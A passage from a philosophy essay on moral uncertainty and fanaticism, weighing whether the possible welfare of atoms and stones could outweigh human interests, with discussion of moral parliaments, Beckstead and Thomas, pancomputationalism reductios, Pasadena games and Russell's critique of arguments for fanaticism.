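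Seats depend on credence and not on stakes, so nobody needs to know *r*. If we counted 10^155 systems instead of 10^80, the generous view would still have one delegate. Dividing the hypothesis let Eva ignore a credence of 0.001 altogether, but it doesn't matter much here. If Fiona split the generous view into 20 versions, they would share the one seat. David_Moss (2025), in *What are the key uncertainties that are well-suited to a parliamentary approach?*, suggests using the method for narrower questions too, such as whether we value invertebrates, and sees an advantage when we want to take account of views in which we have little credence.

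But the bargain depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree, which the model doesn't specify. If each side then keeps its share of the budget, the delegate for atoms can count on $10,000. If the majority decides instead, that delegate has almost nothing to bargain with and may get nothing. This matters most for choices that can't be divided, such as whether to turn a star into cold computers. Fiona has to choose a rule for when the delegates fail to agree, and her credences in the generous and strict views don't determine which one.

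### How Tomasik divides his resources

Tomasik describes the following split of his own attention, work and donations as plausible:

- 10% for clear suffering, such as that of higher animals, especially in nature
- 25% for insects and other creatures that are less certain to be sentient but extremely numerous
- 40% for the digital minds that might exist in the far future
- 25% for the most speculative questions, such as whether we should care about fundamental physics

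He gives writing the essay itself as an example of how he uses the last share, which goes to thinking about whether physics matters rather than to heating tanks of water. He believes that, for the part of his moral parliament that cares about physics, intelligent life is valuable mainly because it might explore physics further and find ways to change its long-term character. A donor who split $100,000 the same way would have $25,000 for such work.

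His 25% seems to reflect how much he cares about these questions, which suits his evaluative reading but makes the split hard to defend to someone who cares about them less. He doesn't derive the figure from a credence. If we gave the welfare of matter a share equal to our illustrative probability of 0.003, it would get $300.

Tomasik feels free to take the wager seriously because concern for physics can receive no more than its 25% share. Someone who adds up expected welfare would object that the other 75% is wasted if atoms matter as much as Tomasik thinks they might. The factions' goals can also conflict. Building digital minds might help one faction but increase the activity in matter that another wants to reduce. Tomasik imagines the factions compromising, with each giving way on what matters less to it.

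### How a little fanaticism spreads

Beckstead and Thomas raise a problem for anyone who handles moral uncertainty by expected utility. Expected utility theory generalises the expected-value method, ranking options by the average of a utility function that needn't be proportional to the amount of good. Their argument makes three assumptions.

1. Every theory in which you have some credence ranks options by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
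2. You also rank options by expected utility, using your own function *u*.
3. If every theory says that A is at least as good as B, you don't prefer B. If one of them also says that A is better, you prefer A.

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

*u* = *a*1 × *u*1 + *a*2 × *u*2 + … + *a*n × *u*n,

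where every weight *a* is above zero. (Harsanyi was concerned with combining the preferences of different people, but the mathematics is the same.) If one of the theories is fanatical, its utility function has no upper limit. Any positive fraction of it has no upper limit either, so neither does *u*, and you are a fanatic as well.

Suppose Fiona mostly believes that value is capped at the equivalent of 10^12 lives, but gives the total view a weight of 10^-50. Saving one person is worth about 1 to her. A 10^-26 chance of saving 10^77 lives is worth 10^-26 × 10^-50 × 10^77, or 10, plus a negligible amount from the capped theory, so she should take the long shot.

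The argument doesn't depend on how large the weights are, so the two-envelopes problem doesn't undermine it. Choosing another unit changes how big the prize has to be, but some prize is always big enough. The argument also implies that someone who is nearly sure that fanaticism is false, and may well be right, should still act like a fanatic.

Beckstead and Thomas allow for exceptions. The third assumption is most plausible when the probabilities of the outcomes don't depend on which theory is true. Theories might also cancel each other out if one treats a payoff as good without limit and another treats it as equally bad, though they regard this as highly exceptional. It may be less exceptional for atoms, since some views would welcome more activity in matter and others would object to it. But the two sides would have to balance exactly, and they couldn't cancel out for a payoff that every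 theory welcomes, such as saving lives.

A fanatical Fiona would not go on caring about atoms for long either. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak further assumptions, a fanatic prefers any chance of an infinite good to any finite good, including the value of any finite number of atoms. They imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain that an infinite good is impossible, and who can use their resources either to build a utopia or to search for an infinite good anyway. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, and continue as they become surer that it will fail.

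Bentham's Bulldog (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more directly in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose you think value is as likely to have a ceiling as not, and you can choose one of three deals.

- Deal A gives you 50,000 units of value if there is a ceiling.
- Deal B gives you 10 billion units if there isn't.
- Deal C gives you a 1 in 10^100 chance of infinite value if there isn't.

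B seems better than A, since it offers far more value at the same probability. C is better than B if you maximise expected value whenever value has no ceiling. By transitivity, C is then better than A, and the argument therefore favours acting like a fanatic. Bentham's Bulldog thinks you can avoid this conclusion only by giving up transitivity, or by holding that 50,000 units on a view with a ceiling outweigh billions on a view without one.

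In a comment on the essay, Michael O'Connor objected that it assumes a single scale of value for all the theories. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument needs no common unit, only the judgement that some outcomes on one theory are clearly better than some outcomes on another. But comparing A with B already requires an assumption about *r*. If the ceiling is 100,000 units, A is worth half of all possible value, and it isn't obvious that 10 billion units on the other view matter more. Someone who accepts Tomasik's argument can say that A and B aren't comparable, so the chain can't start. Beckstead and Thomas's version is stronger because it doesn't depend on such a comparison.

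### The ways out and what they cost

Fiona could give fanaticism zero credence. She would then have to be certain that value has an upper limit, or that some other alternative to fanaticism is correct, and no argument could change her mind. Beckstead and Thomas find it hard to deny that fanatical theories deserve some credence, given the problems with rival theories.

She could instead follow whichever theory she finds most likely, a policy that Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend as "My Favourite Theory". This drops the second and third assumptions. At 99%, the strict view is her favourite, so she helps people. But if she divides it into 100 equally likely versions, which might differ only in some detail about insects, each has a credence of 0.99%. The generous view is then her favourite at 1%, and she has to help the atoms. Following one theory also means ignoring the others even when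 her favourite is indifferent. If her favourite gave atoms no weight, she would have no reason to help them even when she could do so without giving anything up.

Normative externalists such as Brian Weatherson may deny that there is any interesting rule about how moral uncertainty should affect our preferences. On this view, what Fiona ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how likely she thinks each theory is. This removes the argument for becoming a fanatic, but it gives her no advice. And if fanaticism is true, she ought to be a fanatic, however good her reasons for doubting it.

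The moral parliament avoids the argument by giving up the second assumption, since its decisions needn't maximise any single utility function. Rescaling by range or variance also gives it up, because the weights change with the list of options. Anyone who uses one of these methods for moral uncertainty and expected utility for factual uncertainty has to distinguish the two. A 1% chance that atoms suffer is then multiplied by 10^80, while a 1% chance that we should care about what atoms do gets 1% of the budget. Bentham's Bulldog rejects this difference and holds that an even chance that animal suffering isn't bad should affect us exactly as much as an even chance that animals don't suffer. The distinction is especially hard to draw for weakly implemented minds, because people disagree about whether the question they raise is factual or moral.

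Fiona can also be unsure which rule to use. Suppose she has 95% credence in the parliament and 5% in maximising expected choiceworthiness. If she takes an expectation over the two rules, the unlimited stakes under the second can outweigh her 95% credence in the first, and she may be a fanatic again. If she sets up a second parliament to choose between them, expected choiceworthiness gets only five seats out of 100, but she then needs a reason to use a parliament at that level, and she can be unsure about that too. At some point she has to adopt a rule without weighing it against its rivals, and her remaining doubts about it will then not affect what she does.

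## Should one accept the conclusion or give up a premise?

Fiona had to adopt some rule for moral uncertainty without weighing it against every rival. One can respond to the wager more directly by treating its conclusion as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. If it is absurd to put atoms before people, and the premises imply that we should, then at least one premise is false. This kind of argument, called a reductio ad absurdum, doesn't show which premise to reject, and someone who finds the premises more convincing than the supposed absurdity can accept the conclusion instead.

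### Minds everywhere as an objection

Putnam gave the best-known version of this reductio, which doesn't concern ethics. He argued that every ordinary object realises every finite automaton, and concluded that having a mind can't consist in realising the right one, because a stone would then have every kind of mind.

Searle's reason is slightly different. He thinks that whether his wall runs WordStar depends on how somebody chooses to interpret its molecules. Whether you are in pain doesn't depend on anybody's interpretation, so being in pain can't consist in running a program.

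Bishop starts with a robot whose program supposedly gives it experiences. Over a fixed period with known inputs, the program goes through a single series of states, and a stone can match that series. Chalmers would reply that the stone lacks the right counterfactuals. So Bishop imagines deleting, one at a time, the parts of the program that the robot won't use during the period. No deletion changes what the robot does, and he finds it incredible that any of them could dim its experience. After all the deletions, the robot can only follow a fixed series of states, which a stone can match too. Bishop concludes that if the program gives the robot experiences, there are minds everywhere, and he takes this to refute computationalism. The step from the stripped-down robot to the stone is the weakest, because each of the robot's states still causes the next, while someone has to group the stone's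 states to fit.

Tomasik accepts the implication that Putnam found absurd. He responds similarly to Keith Ward, a Christian philosopher who said that if people were only complicated mechanisms, he would respect them no more than atoms. Ward infers that people are more than mechanisms, while Tomasik infers that atoms deserve a little respect, though far less than people, who are vastly more complex.

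Which of these reactions is reasonable depends on how confident we were in each claim beforehand. Suppose Grace and Hugo both start with a credence of 40% in computationalism and 99% in the claim that stones have no minds. Grace gives a 5% credence to the claim that implementation is permissive enough for stones to run minds, while Hugo, impressed by Putnam's proof, gives it 95%. They first treat the three claims as independent, but then notice that the claims can't all be true, so they rule out that combination and scale up the probabilities of the other combinations.

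| Claim | Grace before | Grace after | Hugo before | Hugo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computationalism | 40% | 38.8% | 40% | 3.8% |
| Permissive implementation | 5% | 3.1% | 95% | 92.0% |
| Stones have no minds | 99% | 99.0% | 99% | 98.4% |

Grace responds mostly by lowering her credence in the permissive account, as Chalmers would, while Hugo gives up computationalism, as Putnam did. Grace's credence that computationalism and the permissive account are both true falls from 2% to 0.02%, which is still above zero.

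The result depends heavily on the 99%, which needs some support. The effect of anaesthetics is better evidence for it than the fact that a stone has no nerves and does nothing interesting. If every object realises every automaton, an anaesthetised brain still realises the automaton of the waking patient, and it is hard to see why the patient's experience should stop. The facts about the stone are weak evidence because someone who accepts the permissive account expects them too.

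### Whether a repugnant conclusion is evidence

According to the ethical version of the reductio, stones can't have welfare because, if they did, we might have to neglect people for their sake. One objection is that a claim can be true even if we find its ethical consequences unacceptable. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, recount the case of Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors kept her intubated for months without sedation because they wrongly assumed she wasn't conscious. If sedating her had been ruinously expensive, that would have been a reason to hope she felt nothing, but not evidence that she felt nothing.

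We also can't simply start from our confidence that people matter more than stones. Most of that confidence probably comes from believing that stones feel nothing, so using it to prove that stones feel nothing would count the same belief twice. Someone who learned that a stone contained a million people in agony would presumably become less sure that it was all right to ignore the stone.

Someone who takes the hypothesis to be purely factual can revise the ethics instead. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that if everything is conscious and some things lack moral status, then consciousness isn't enough for moral status. One can then accept that a stone has experiences while denying that this is enough to make it matter morally.

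The ethical reductio is stronger if the hypothesis is partly evaluative. Suppose Tomasik is right that counting the repulsion of two protons as suffering is partly a decision about what to care about. We ordinarily test a moral standard by its implications for action. If following a standard would mean abandoning sick children to help protons, that is a reason to choose another one. We can't object that the protons might really be suffering anyway, because on this view there is no further fact about whether they are.

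Tomasik could reply that moral feelings conflict. He says he feels a little sympathy for a water droplet once he sees it as, like himself, a collection of molecules that responds to its surroundings. His concern for physics is therefore partly emotional, and a critic who appeals to intuition has to weigh this feeling too. But feeling slight sympathy for a droplet is very different from being willing to put droplets first, which goes against Tomasik's own feelings.

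In our illustrative calculation, we gave the hypothesis a credence of 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.003. On Tomasik's view, a repugnant conclusion could be a reason to lower the last two numbers, which concern whether weak minds have good or bad states and how much they count. It gives us no reason to lower the second, because our reaction to the conclusion has no bearing on whether a stone's parts depend on one another in the right way.

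### How far a reductio can lower a credence

Suppose we allow the sense of absurdity to count as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, gives its effect:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false).

In the earlier case of 100 people and a million weak minds, the break-even point for *p* × *w* was 1 in 10,000. With a weight of one hundredth, a credence of 10% would have to fall to 1% before one could ignore the weak minds. Evidence that is eleven times more likely if the hypothesis is false than if it is true would be enough, because it would lower the odds from 1:9 to 1:99.

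If an atom has a weight of 10^-20, our credence that atoms have welfare has to fall below 10^-50 before the people alive today outweigh the 10^80 atoms in expected value. Starting from 0.003, the evidence would have to be about 3 × 10^47 times more likely if atoms have no welfare than if they do. A reductio with a strength of 1,000 to 1, which is strong by the standards of most arguments, lowers the credence only to three in a million, and we would need sixteen independent pieces of evidence that strong. The comparison with Bostrom's 10^58 possible lives was between 10^60 life-years and 10^90 atom-years, so its break-even point for *p* × *w* was 10^-30. At the same weight per atom, the credence then has to fall only to 10^-10, which would take three such pieces of evidence.

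Independent evidence is hard to find here because one person's many feelings of absurdity probably have a common source, which may also be unreliable. If there is at least a one-in-a-million chance that we would find the hypothesis just as absurd if it were true, our reaction is at most a million times more likely if it is false. The reaction can then lower a credence of 0.003 only to about 3 × 10^-9. At a weight of 10^-20, the atoms would still count for as much as 3 × 10^51 people.

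Someone who keeps the other premises may therefore be able to use the reductio to reject a small version of the wager, but not the large one. To reject the large one, they would have to use the reductio against either expected value or the adding up of welfare.

### Which premise to blame

One way to find the faulty premise is to remove stones from the argument and see whether an equally hard-to-accept conclusion still follows. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give an example with insects. Suppose we owe a being moral concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain, and the average insect has at least a millionth of a person's capacity. There are about 10^19 insects, so together they count for at least as much as 10^13 people, a thousand times the human population. Their well-being might then be our highest priority.

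The insect example doesn't depend on computationalism or on a tiny probability, so someone who finds it as absurd as the wager should doubt the step from many small capacities to one large total. Charity Z has a tiny chance of success but concerns only ordinary human lives, so someone who finds it equally absurd should doubt expected value. Someone who accepts the conclusions about the insects and Charity Z, but not the one about atoms, has better reason to doubt the hypothesis about matter.

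Giving up the total view wouldn't protect human priority from every argument of this kind. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also consider the principle that any being able to deliberate consciously at a human level deserves at least equal rights, and they apply it to artificial systems that may soon have this ability. If a stone fully implemented a human mind, as unlimited pancomputationalism implies, that mind would also deserve at least equal rights, regardless of how many other such minds there were.

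The two authors agree only that certain familiar principles, together with plausible science, imply that humanity deserves far less priority than it gets. One is tempted to accept that conclusion, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify the principles. They criticise three recent books, by Birch, Sebo and the anthropologist Webb Keane, for leading readers close to such conclusions and then retreating to modest ones, perhaps without good reason.

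They also doubt that appeals to caution can decide such cases. If a runaway trolley will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour, caution could mean saving the ants, which count for ten people if each ant counts for a millionth of a person. But it could also mean not sacrificing a person because of a guess about ants. A similar guess about stones is far shakier, so there is more reason to favour the second kind of caution.

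Birch's criterion for taking precautions would probably exclude stones. He asks policymakers to take precautions for "sentience candidates", which include all adult vertebrates, octopuses and crabs. A being is a candidate only if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and we know enough to identify what might harm it and design precautions. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong read the second condition as partly practical, and remark that an omnipotent God would fail it because we have little idea what would harm God. We know no more about what would harm a stone. The criterion is a sensible limit on policy, but it doesn't show that stones feel nothing.

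### What defenders of fanaticism accept

People who keep expected value have to accept some startling choices. Wilkinson imagines that you have $2,000 to give away. A malaria charity would certainly use it to prevent one death. A research project might use it to discover how to run blissful minds forever on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. Even if the chance of success is 1 in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value, because success would create infinitely many blissful lives. This would be true even if the malaria charity could save a billion people. Fanaticism leads to the same choice if the number of blissful lives is finite but large enough.

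Fanaticism doesn't by itself commit anyone to helping atoms, because the welfare in matter might not be a large enough prize.

Wilkinson answers the charge of absurdity by citing research on how badly people reason about small risks. Jurors convict as readily on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Many people judged an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than an operation with none. These findings are a good reason to distrust our instincts about low probabilities, but they don't show that the fanatical judgement is correct. Wilkinson also notes that we greatly overestimate some probabilities when examples come easily to mind, a mistake that would make long shots look too attractive.

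Monton argues that we live only once, so we can't repeat an unlikely gamble often enough for it to succeed. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that if all of them maximise expected value, even fanatical gambles will eventually succeed. This reply works for gambles that succeed or fail independently, but not for the wager, because if matter has no welfare, every attempt to help it fails.

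### Gambles better than all their prizes

Fanaticism also conflicts with very simple principles of choice. Beckstead and Thomas show this with a generalised St. Petersburg game, which they construct without assuming expected value. For any good prize, fanaticism implies that there is a second prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of the second prize, a 1/4 chance of the third, a 1/8 chance of the fourth, and so on, is then better than every prize it could yield.

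Suppose you hold a ticket for one such gamble and a friend holds a ticket for another just like it. Whatever your friend wins, they would rather have your unplayed ticket. Yet your ticket was no better than theirs before they played. It seems that an option that is better than every possible result of another must be better than that other option. Fanatics have to deny this or an even more basic principle.

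Beliefs about matter can produce a gamble like this. Suppose Anna is unsure how much welfare she could create in matter, and each time the amount doubles, its probability halves. If there is no largest possible amount, the expected value is infinite, even though she is certain that the actual amount is finite.

A fanatic can't give atoms top priority either, because any chance of infinite value takes precedence over them. From slightly stronger assumptions, Beckstead and Thomas derive the stronger result that a higher chance of an infinite good is better than a lower one, whatever finite goods come with the lower chance. An act that raises that chance by 10^-100 is then better than one that gives every atom in the observable universe a blissful existence for a trillion years.

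Accepting the conclusion may change less in practice than it seems to. A flourishing civilisation would be in a good position both to improve finite lives and to find an infinite good if there is one, so the same policies might serve both aims. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that the reasons would still be strange. Your main reason not to smoke might be that you could live long enough for someone to give you infinite happiness, while avoiding lung cancer might be only a minor reason.

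### Infinitely many minds in one stone

Unlimited pancomputationalism would bring infinite value into the argument. There are infinitely many finite automata, and if a stone realises all of them, it realises infinitely many versions of happy and miserable human lives. Unless the weights on these lives shrink fast enough, the stone contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, and subtracting one from the other gives no definite total.

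If an interpretation's weight halves with each extra bit needed to specify it, and the interpretations are written in a prefix-free code, the total weight is finite. But someone with a one-in-a-trillion credence that all interpretations count equally still has an infinite amount at stake, because a trillionth of infinity is infinite.

This doesn't strengthen the case for helping stones, because nothing we do to a stone changes which automata it realises. These minds therefore don't affect the ranking of acts if we compare acts by what they change. But if we compare acts by the total value of the world, no act is better than any other, since the total still has no definite value after we add a happy person. Saving a child would then be no better than letting the child die, which is harder to accept than the wager's conclusion. The ethical reductio of the unlimited form is then that it makes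 all our efforts pointless for anyone who judges acts by the world's total welfare, not that it ranks stones above people.

### Expected values that don't exist

Similar trouble can arise when every possible outcome is finite. In the Pasadena game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* flips, the payoff has a size of 2^*n*/*n*, and it is good if *n* is odd and bad if *n* is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

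1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

If we add the terms in this order, their sum approaches about 0.69. If we take one gain and then two losses each time, the sum approaches about 0.35. Other orders can give any total. Since no order is the correct one, the game has no expected value, and expected value can't rank it against any other option.

Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our real choices may have the same defect. Any chance that someone will one day play a Pasadena game for moral stakes would leave the future without an expected value. He doesn't rely on this argument, because we may know that nobody will ever play such a game. His main argument concerns a date so distant that our evidence supports no specific predictions about what happens afterwards. It would be overconfident to give zero probability to valuable life lasting until then. He argues that our evidence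 about the value of what happens after that date plausibly leaves the future's expected value undefined.

If so, anyone who counts all lives equally, adds up their value and ranks options by expected value alone can never say that one real option is better than another. Wilkinson calls this a dire reductio of combining these three commitments. He thinks we can keep all three if we extend expected value theory to cover such cases, although several existing extensions aren't strong enough.

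The problem also affects the suggestion that, because we are ignorant about matter, the possible benefits and harms to it cancel out. Suppose heating all the matter within reach is as likely to help it by any given amount as to harm it by that amount. If the probability of each amount only halves when the amount doubles, and there is no largest amount, then the expected benefit and the expected harm are both infinite, and their difference is undefined instead of zero.

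### Russell on the arguments for fanaticism

These drawbacks might be worth accepting if the arguments for fanaticism were strong enough. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines two of the best and finds neither persuasive.

Beckstead and Thomas's argument relies on the idea that distant events we can't affect shouldn't change how our options rank. One way to make this precise is separability, the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it is still better when we add the same distant gamble to both. Russell uses three gambles to show that separability can't hold in general if only the number of happy lives matters.

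Gamble W is the St. Petersburg game, which creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives depending on when a coin first lands heads. Gambles X and Y also depend on a separate bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes.

| Bonus coin | First heads | W | X | Y | X + Y | Two copies of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
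| Heads | Flip 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | Flip 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | Flip 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | Flip 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven. W creates one more life at each probability, so it is better than X, and it is better than Y for the same reason. By separability, W here and a copy of W in a distant galaxy should be better than X here and Y there. But the two pairs create the same number of lives however the coins land.

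A weaker form of separability, which applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, avoids this contradiction and still supports fanaticism. Russell finds it hard to see why we should believe the weaker form if the general idea behind it is false.

Wilkinson's argument has a similar problem. It relies on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Russell shows that this principle counts against fanaticism. If one of two independent St. Petersburg tickets pays slightly more at every probability, it is the better ticket. But whatever prize it pays will be worth less than the other ticket unplayed, so we would never prefer the richer ticket after learning its prize. A more limited principle about learning does support fanaticism about either goods or harms, but only with several further assumptions.

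Russell thinks fanaticism has lost much of its appeal as a simple and systematic theory, because it needs restricted versions of principles that some rival theories can keep in full, though he doesn't conclude that it is false. So someone who accepts the wager because expected value and the total view seem tidier than common sense has less reason to do so.

One of the rivals keeps separability by giving our region and the distant universe separate ceilings on value. This wouldn't make people take priority again on Ben's view, which gives an atom 10^-20 of a person's weight. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, which on his view matter as much as 10^30 people. If those atoms are doing well, even a ceiling of a trillion lives for the Earth alone would leave almost no room for people to make things better. Russell finds all the consistent views strange and thinks it is too early to be confident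 in any of them.
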